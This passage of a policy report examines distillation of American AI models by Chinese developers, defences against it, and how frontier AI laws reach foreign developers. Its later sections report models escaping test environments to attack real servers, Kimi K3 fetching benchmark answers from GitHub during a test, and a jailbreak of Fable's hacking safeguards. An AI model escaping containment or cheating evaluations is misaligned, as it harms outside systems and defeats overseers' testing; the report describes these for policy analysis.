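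Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October and November. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Some American firms also object to how Washington has framed the issue. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter that summer asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation.

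Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and it competes with the companies it names. The independent evidence is thinner. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for the Straits Times article, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The documents mostly concern smaller models with selected skills, so they show that distillation is common but not how much it contributed to K3 or GLM-5.3. One comparison of the words that different models overuse suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this, and has heard similar suggestions about Anthropic training on DeepSeek's data.

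The strongest evidence that followers depend on distilling American models is reports that some of them slowed down when the leaders tightened their defences. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The Business Times reports that the safeguards slowed Moonshot too. However, the sources are anonymous, and new American limits on overseas computing, which may also have caused delays, took effect the same month. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions, and nobody has yet given a precise answer.

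### Countermeasures

The new defences Anthropic described on 12 October limit how Claude's reasoning can move between accounts, use a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalise persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that these measures cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that, in its own automated tests, attempts to extract its models' reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. No outside body has published a check of either company's figures.

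A 90% cut in the tokens followers collect might not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. If other followers collected as much, a 90% cut would leave each of them 10 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek used, and a 99% cut would leave one billion, which is less. The comparison is crude, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and Anthropic protects Claude's. But it shows that the difference between 90% and 99% matters a lot.

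Anthropic says that its defences have led it to turn away significant revenue and required some developers to update their software. It puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company expects a continuing contest with those trying to get round the new measures, but had not yet met a very sophisticated and persistent attempt.

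A company's defences against distillation are also less effective when followers can distil other companies' models instead. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai tried to distil Claude Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. Open-weight models have no such protection, so followers can freely distil from each other.

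### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would make all the other routes unnecessary. The thief would have the complete model at once, free of the monitoring on the leader's servers, and would need only enough hardware to run it. The American accusations above concern outputs, and none alleges that a Chinese company took a leading model's weights. Keeping a model off the market offers little protection against theft, because the weights exist from the day training ends. A leader that holds a model back for six months has to guard the weights throughout that time, before anyone outside can use the model.

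### What the leader can stop by holding back

Distillation depends most on leaders releasing their models, because the follower needs a model's answers to train on. Epoch AI points out that leaders could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Copying ideas depends only partly on release, since an announcement can be enough to show rivals that a method works. Even without any releases, followers would benefit from falling costs, their own research, their chips and the movement of staff.

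Suppose a company finished a model in January, but a law led it to delay the release until July. A follower that relied on distillation could not start until July, so its model might arrive up to six months later. A follower that relied on cheaper training and its own research would finish on the same date with or without the law, but its lag would look six months shorter if measured from the public release.

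Real followers use both methods, and the mix probably varies with the kind of release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model's skills, and so slow the updates between flagships. Limits on computing power have more effect on pretraining, the long first stage that a new flagship needs. If he is right, a leader that holds back its model would delay a follower's next update more than its next flagship.

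It is harder to estimate how many months distillation saves a follower. If it cuts the compute a follower needs by two-thirds, which would fit Epoch AI's "several-fold", the follower would need about 13 months of ordinary efficiency gains to make up for losing it. That is hard to reconcile with the projection Tom's Hardware reported, in which Chinese developers would fall only nine months behind in total after losing both chips and American outputs. Either distillation saves less compute on flagship models than on the tests Epoch looked at, or followers would make up for its loss faster than average efficiency gains imply. In both cases, a rule that delays the leader's release would gain less time than the compute figures suggest.

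## Do these laws reach a developer abroad?

The four laws that matter most here can all apply to a foreign company: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. The three American laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no Chinese model seems to have come close, so Chinese developers currently have no obligations under them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The largest Chinese models exceed it, but the EU has few ways to enforce the law against a company with no European office.

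### California

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

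Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

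Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but had revenue below $500 million would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but would face no civil penalty under the law if it didn't.

SB 53 contains no clause limiting it to companies based in California or to models offered there. *Deploying* a model means making it available to someone else for use, modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment, as does selling access. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

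The legislature knew that this left followers out. It found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year to keep them focused on developers "at the frontier". If the threshold rises as the leaders' training runs grow, followers will stay below it for longer.

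SB 53 also does little to lighten a leading developer's duties once a follower has caught up. A developer can disregard the risk from information that people could easily get elsewhere, but not if the other source is an AI model. If Moonshot published a model that explained how to make a nerve agent, an American developer could not use that as a reason to disregard the same risk from its own model.

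### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that came closer to covering followers. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this version also counted models distilled from a frontier model, including by training on its outputs, as frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. A Chinese developer that had distilled Claude could therefore have been covered at a fraction of 10^26 operations, provided it had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The state would have had to prove the distillation, which Moonshot, for one, denies.

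The final version has no such provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and most of its duties, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Again, only large developers face penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

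New York's law also explicitly applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The law doesn't cover a model that a Chinese company trains and uses only in China, but it probably covers one that New Yorkers can subscribe to or download. MultiState thinks this clause could help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade beyond its borders. California's law has no similar clause and may be more vulnerable.

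Large developers must also register with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They have to name their main owners, give a point of contact and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its thresholds, maximum penalties and 72-hour deadline match New York's. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to register from January 2027 if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state. From 2028 they must also hire an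 independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report, which neither California nor New York requires.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms. *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time, including for free. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not cover models used only for research or development before release, so a Chinese developer has no obligations under the Act for a model it uses only for that purpose.

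A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it considers that model just as risky. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must also meet the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as providing technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

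The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion, many times what any of the three American states could impose for a single violation. For a start-up, the maximum would usually be €15 million.

### Which Chinese developers pass the thresholds?

In an estimate reported in October 2026, Epoch AI put the largest Chinese training run at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold and twice the European one. The state laws would not cover any Chinese model unless that estimate were too low by a factor of five.

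It is an estimate because the developers rarely publish the figures. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how many chips or how much data it used to train Kimi K3, but it has disclosed that about 104 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token it processes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

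At that rate, K3 passed the EU's threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. The company used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, a much smaller model from 2025, so K3 very probably passed it. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to pass the American threshold. The formula covers only the first stage of training, so the true total is higher, but the later stages would have to use several times as much computation as the first to bring K3 near 10^26.

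The conglomerates Alibaba and Tencent easily meet the revenue test, because they earn far more than $500 million a year from their other businesses. It is less clear whether the start-ups meet it. The Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* describes DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as unprofitable, but an unprofitable company can still have revenue above $500 million. Alibaba's revenue would count towards Moonshot's only if Alibaba controlled the company, and Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* describes Alibaba only as a backer.

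The table applies these tests to five developers. The compute figures for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max come from Luong, and the figure for R1 comes from Epoch AI.

| Developer and model | Training compute | California, New York and Illinois (over 10^26) | Large developer (revenue over $500 million) | EU systemic-risk duties (over 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 (American, for comparison) | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Yes, with affiliates | Covered |
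| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Yes | Covered |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Undisclosed, about 2 × 10^25 at most | Not covered | Unclear | Very probably covered |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Undisclosed, about 2 × 10^25 at most | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered unless the Commission designates it |

The compute test matters more than the revenue test because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations. Alibaba is one of the richest companies in the industry, but it has not passed that threshold, so the state laws place no obligations on it.

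This could change as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some of those will probably be Chinese, though American restrictions may delay them. VOA reports that since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule has covered large overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and that some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

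Even without the restrictions, followers might stay below the threshold while their models become more dangerous, because training a model of a given capability takes less computation over time. By the time a Chinese developer trains its first model above 10^26 operations, it may already have published several that are as capable as models the American laws covered when those models were new.

### Open weights and modified models

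The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the ordinary duties. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption makes sense for smaller models, since anyone can examine a published model directly.

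The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, because publishing the weights lets outsiders study a model but doesn't show whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities or did anything about the ones it found. Another reason, given in the preamble to the Act, is that the measures required for compliance are harder to take after an open model is released. Among Chinese models, R1 would therefore get the exemption, but Kimi K3 probably would not.

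Anyone who downloads one of these models can train it further. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain how the Commission interprets the Act. As issued in July 2025, they treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is nearly 7 × 10^24, more than DeepSeek used for the whole of R1. Someone who removed K3's safeguards with a little extra training would fall far below the threshold, even though the result could be more dangerous than the original.

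The American laws instead add the compute for a model's original training to whatever a developer adds later. A company that started from a Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and used more than 8 × 10^25 of its own to improve it would pass the threshold, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether original training by a different company counts. If it does, Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, could become a frontier developer by adding enough training of its own, while Moonshot stayed exempt.

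### Enforcement against a company with no local office

Suppose that in 2028 Moonshot released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million. The company would clearly come under the New York law if New Yorkers could download the model, and the attorney general could sue. But if Moonshot had no staff, property or bank account in the United States, New York would need a Chinese court's help to collect on a judgment, and the court would have little reason to give it.

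States have more leverage over a company that sells its own service to their residents. Moonshot earns money from foreign subscribers, and a court could make it harder for American payment companies or cloud providers to deal with it. But Moonshot could then close its service to Americans and leave the weights online, so the state's action would leave them with only the version of the model that nobody monitors.

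The next obvious target is whoever runs the model in the United States. An American cloud company that offered Kimi K3 to its customers would have offices, assets and lawyers there. But the RAISE Act would not cover it, because companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California and Illinois definitions also depend on who trained the model. A government that wanted to act against hosts would need a different kind of law, such as a ban on offering certain foreign models.

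The EU tries to reach foreign providers by requiring them to appoint a representative inside the EU before they release a model there. According to the summary of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the EU's AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that regulators can fine the representative as well as the provider. The Commission therefore has someone within its reach who has a strong reason to insist on compliance. But a company that ignores the Act altogether will not appoint anyone. The Commission could then fine the company, though it may be unable to collect the money, and order the model off the European market. That order could remove the model from a European host's catalogue but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

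Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Chinese developers are complying. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show how they will meet their duties. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025, but neither was Meta, which refused to sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them, but it does not have to announce each request. In California, a Chinese developer has nothing to file while its models stay below 10^26 training operations. Most of what covered developers send the state is confidential, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries of the incident reports, starting in 2027.

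New York's register will be more open because the law requires the state to publish the names of the large developers that have filed. That requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A Chinese developer will have to register only after one of its models has passed 10^26 operations and its revenue has passed $500 million, and its name will appear only if it chooses to comply.

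## Does a rule on the leader alone change what the world can get?

For now, laws on frontier developers bind the leaders and leave most followers alone. Such a rule can still change what the world can get, depending on what it makes the leader do and whether followers need the leader's model to build their own. Critics call these rules pointless because, if an open model with the same abilities arrives a few months later, the rule has cost American companies money and kept nothing from anyone. That is true of some rules but not others.

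### The availability argument

When a company holds back a model that is unusually good at hacking, it loses sales, and its customers go without a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Once a follower publishes an equally good model, the delay no longer protects anyone, but the company still has its legal duties.

The delay may also affect the wrong people. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a formal model in which withholding a release delays only people who can't get a comparable AI model another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group might be able to steal the weights, distil the hosted version or use a foreign release, but a small security team usually can't. Commey adds that this doesn't settle whether to withhold a release, because an immediate release also helps casual attackers, who have few other options.

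Several people made versions of this argument in the summer of 2026. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, thinks controls on model weights are a poor tool because anyone can copy weights at almost no cost and copies are already all over the world. He would rather have companies secure their own laboratories and monitor who uses their services. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* calls a permanent block on the best models unworkable, and estimates that the chip shortage and tighter defences against distillation will hold Chinese developers back by "months, or a year at most". Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen pointed to the unfortunate timing of American restrictions.

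All of them objected to restrictions on who may use a model. The Economist supports testing before release, followed by a staggered rollout to trusted institutions. Stout's proposals would give the leading developers more to do.

The argument assumes that followers escape the rule, catch up quickly and publish their weights. So far the best Chinese developers have mostly done so, though they may take longer to catch up on the most dangerous abilities. The argument also assumes that followers would have reached the same abilities on the same date whatever the leader did, and this assumption gets the least attention.

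### What a delay does to the date

Suppose the leader's model is ready in month 0, and a follower normally publishes an equally capable open model in month 5. A rule makes the leader wait *d* months before release.

An independent follower still publishes in month 5, while one that has to train on the leader's released model publishes in month 5 + *d*.

| Leader's delay | Leader's hosted version | Open version, independent follower | Open version, dependent follower |
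|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| 2 months | Month 2 | Month 5 | Month 7 |
| 5 months | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 10 |
| 8 months | Month 8 | Month 5 | Month 13 |

If the follower is independent of the leader, delaying the leader does not postpone the open version. A two-month delay keeps the leader's model from everyone outside the company for two months, but it shortens the period in which people can get the ability only from a provider that monitors its customers, from five months to three. With an eight-month delay, the public would get the unmonitored version first.

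If the follower depends on the leader, the open version always comes five months after the leader's release, so each month the leader waits makes everybody wait a month longer.

A real follower probably falls somewhere between these two cases. If a share *s* of its monthly progress comes from the leader's released model, a delay of *d* months sets it back *s* × *d* months, so the open version arrives in month 5 + *s* × *d*. If half its progress comes from the leader and the delay is two months, the open version arrives in month 6.

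The economic model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, suggests that this share is high. In it, a follower country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. At 81%, a two-month delay would move the open version to about month 6.6. But Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and derived the 81% from another group's judgments about how quickly a follower would catch up. The 81% also covers everything that spreads from the leader, including ideas that would spread without any release. In the model, the leader's contribution shrinks as the follower closes the gap, so a follower nearly level with the leader would depend on it much less.

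A fixed arrival month is also a simplification. Commey treats the date as random and gives each route to the capability its own probability. Closing one route makes an early arrival less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Do followers need the newest model?

The best-documented dispute about this concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest public model, to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

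*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. He left out an earlier release on 9 June, but Anthropic withdrew the model three days later, so Moonshot could have used the public version for less than three weeks in total.

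In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 or on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. He explains that developers mainly use a stronger model's answers early in post-training, to show their own model how to reason in a new field. The long process of filtering data and training by trial and error that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. But Lambert thinks Fable could help later models.

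There is evidence that Moonshot AI's K3 learned something from Claude. After K3 launched, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which the model gave its name as Claude in a significant share of its answers. In February, Anthropic had counted more than 3.4 million exchanges that it attributed to fake accounts run by Moonshot. Both findings are consistent with Moonshot having trained K3 on output from older Claude models, which would still have been available if Fable had been delayed.

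A follower can depend heavily on the leaders in general but hardly at all on the particular model a rule holds back. For a one-off delay, the evidence therefore favours something close to the independent case. If a quarter of the follower's progress came from the newest model, a two-month delay would postpone the open version by only two weeks. A rule that delayed every release would have somewhat more effect, because the older models that followers train on would also have arrived later. Nobody has measured how much followers depend on the leaders' models, and the dependence may be greater than Lambert thinks if tighter defences did slow Z.ai and Moonshot in November, as anonymous sources claim.

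### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government held back a leading model in June 2026, using an export control order rather than a law on frontier developers.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

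On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers to restrict access to an AI model.

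The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. A single safety filter ended the 18-day standoff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but concedes that it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Testers at CAISI, a government body, examined the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

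During the standoff, Anthropic ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the order did not keep these particular abilities from anyone. Companies could already download Kimi K2.7, and no government could have recalled it.

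Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The result also doesn't rule out the more serious risk that a better bypass could have unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so nobody could have got the same ability from a follower's model that month.

Critics focused on the effect abroad. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers in any country could download and run it themselves. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that Washington had taught foreign governments and businesses that they could lose access to American AI overnight. It notes that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must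 have come before the order, though, and Kitson reports that companies such as Coinbase and Shopify moved to Chinese models to cut costs. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals would stop many engineers from using their own company's model.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, since every company's safeguards have such gaps. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. The Economist thought the government was making up rules as it went along, but understood why it wanted to act before a disaster.

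The case for the order is that within 18 days the developer had closed the gap and had promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards before broad release. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, accept that a Mythos-class model with failed guardrails could have given a hostile user real advantages against banks and infrastructure. All of this depended on the model being hosted.

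### Reporting duties and release bans

The Fable order stopped sales of a company's flagship product worldwide. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish and report information, and don't make them wait for permission to release a model.

In the example above, these duties cause almost no delay, so both versions arrive when they would have arrived anyway. Reporting duties exist mainly to inform officials and the public, so critics are right that they don't reduce what the world can get, but this is a weak objection. If an open model will match the leader's in month 5, the risk assessment the leader publishes in month 0 also gives an early description of what that open model might do.

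Pre-release testing falls in between. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' hacking abilities. If the leader held a model back for 30 days, a follower working independently would catch up no later, and one that drew a quarter of its progress from that model would catch up about a week later. Whether the review is worth the burden on the leader depends on how defenders use the month's notice.

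Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that domestic rules have to slow an industry down. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, while Chinese developers were catching up. This shows that a fast-moving industry can live with some review before release, but not how much a review of dangerous capabilities would slow developers down, because the Chinese assessments also enforce controls on content.

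### When the harm starts inside the laboratory

A model can be dangerous before outsiders get hold of it, contrary to what the availability argument assumes. In July 2026, during an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI's models combined several unknown software flaws, escaped their test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Anadolu Agency reported later that month that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

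In both cases the developer was running the model, so a follower's open release five months later could not have caused the damage or undone it. A rule about how leaders test and contain their models can therefore prevent harm even if every ability becomes public soon afterwards. California's requirement to report on the risks of internal use is a modest rule of this kind. The EU's Act is weaker here because it doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research before release. A ban on release would not prevent such incidents, and could give a model more time to cause them by keeping it in the laboratory for longer.

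Followers' models raise the same problem. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks when the model found it could reach GitHub, a code-sharing website. K3 downloaded the official files for the benchmark it was taking and searched them for the answers. The company's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the test environment had a leak but that K3's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails (quoted in Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*).

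Frontier Security ran the test itself, using Inspect, a free tool published by UK AISI, though some press coverage, including The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), described the incident as an escape from a British government test. The institute called the company's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the tool. The incident was much milder than OpenAI's. The environment allowed some outgoing connections, so K3 didn't have to break through anything, and it attacked no outside system.

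The American incidents happened inside two companies that regulators can question. But Moonshot had already published K3's weights, so anyone can give the model a computer and an internet connection, and containing it is then up to them. A rule on the leader's laboratory doesn't affect how they run it.

Hugging Face used a follower's model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Safeguards that a leader adds to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters deliberately block some harmless requests.

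### Have followers copied the leaders' precautions?

Rules on leaders could still influence followers by example. Chinese developers copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, and they might copy a safety practice too, especially if foreign customers came to expect it.

Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners and sold the public a safer version. Five months later Moonshot took a similar step, leaving cybersecurity data out of the training of the published Kimi K3.1 Pro. This looks like a change of policy, because K3's safeguards had blocked none of the attacks in July's tests. Moonshot could have had its own reasons, including pressure from Beijing or Washington, and no public evidence ties the decision to an American rule.

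Followers have been slower to join shared schemes such as the EU's Code of Practice. After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of *jailbreaks*, the techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners and invited other providers to join. But such a scale is less useful for open models, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak.

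The Chinese government has moved in a similar direction to the leaders, for its own reasons. In September 2024, a year before California passed its law, a Chinese framework raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. In May 2026, before the American incidents became public, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's models had done in July. Chinese regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

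China has not adopted every American idea. It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic wants, and relies instead on security assessments and outside testing. But it has held back its own developers before. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, and released several of their main products once the rules took effect that August.

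## What is a head start worth, and to whom?

A rule on the leader rarely changes when a follower publishes, but it can give people warning of what is coming. Suppose a leading company finds in March that its new model can break into a typical hospital's network, and in October a follower publishes an open model that can do the same. For seven months, few people can misuse this ability, and at least the leading company knows it exists. The value of those months depends on what people do with them and on who can use the leader's model in the meantime.

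### Adapting instead of preventing

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use the months of a head start to prepare for an AI ability instead of trying to permanently stop its spread. She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons. To keep AI that could help make a weapon away from terrorists, the paper proposes that governments track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, protect the strongest models' weights from theft, and push AI companies to detect and refuse malicious use.

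Toner accepts that AI may make mass attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them. Her objection is that a government can track the most capable models of the day, because building them takes enormous numbers of chips, but can't track a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, because that takes less computing power every year. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

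Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could use it to help power companies rework their security, get new AI abilities into defensive software, or plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and paying for vaccines that work against many strains. Toner offers these as illustrations and says she is no expert in either field.

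Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when everyone has the ability, and Toner approves of leaders keeping their newest models private while open equivalents follow months later. Better forecasting can lengthen it by making the warning come sooner, and first-instance rules can do more to bring the warning forward than to delay the spread. If a law had required the company in the example to test its model during training, it might have found the hacking ability in January. Hospitals would then have had nine months instead of seven, without any delay to anyone's release. But someone would have had to tell the hospitals, and most of what developers report to California is confidential.

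Toner doesn't claim that this will always work. Several new threats might arrive within a year or two, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have little experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves. She suspects that many who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can adapt, which is close to her own position.

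### What adaptation consists of

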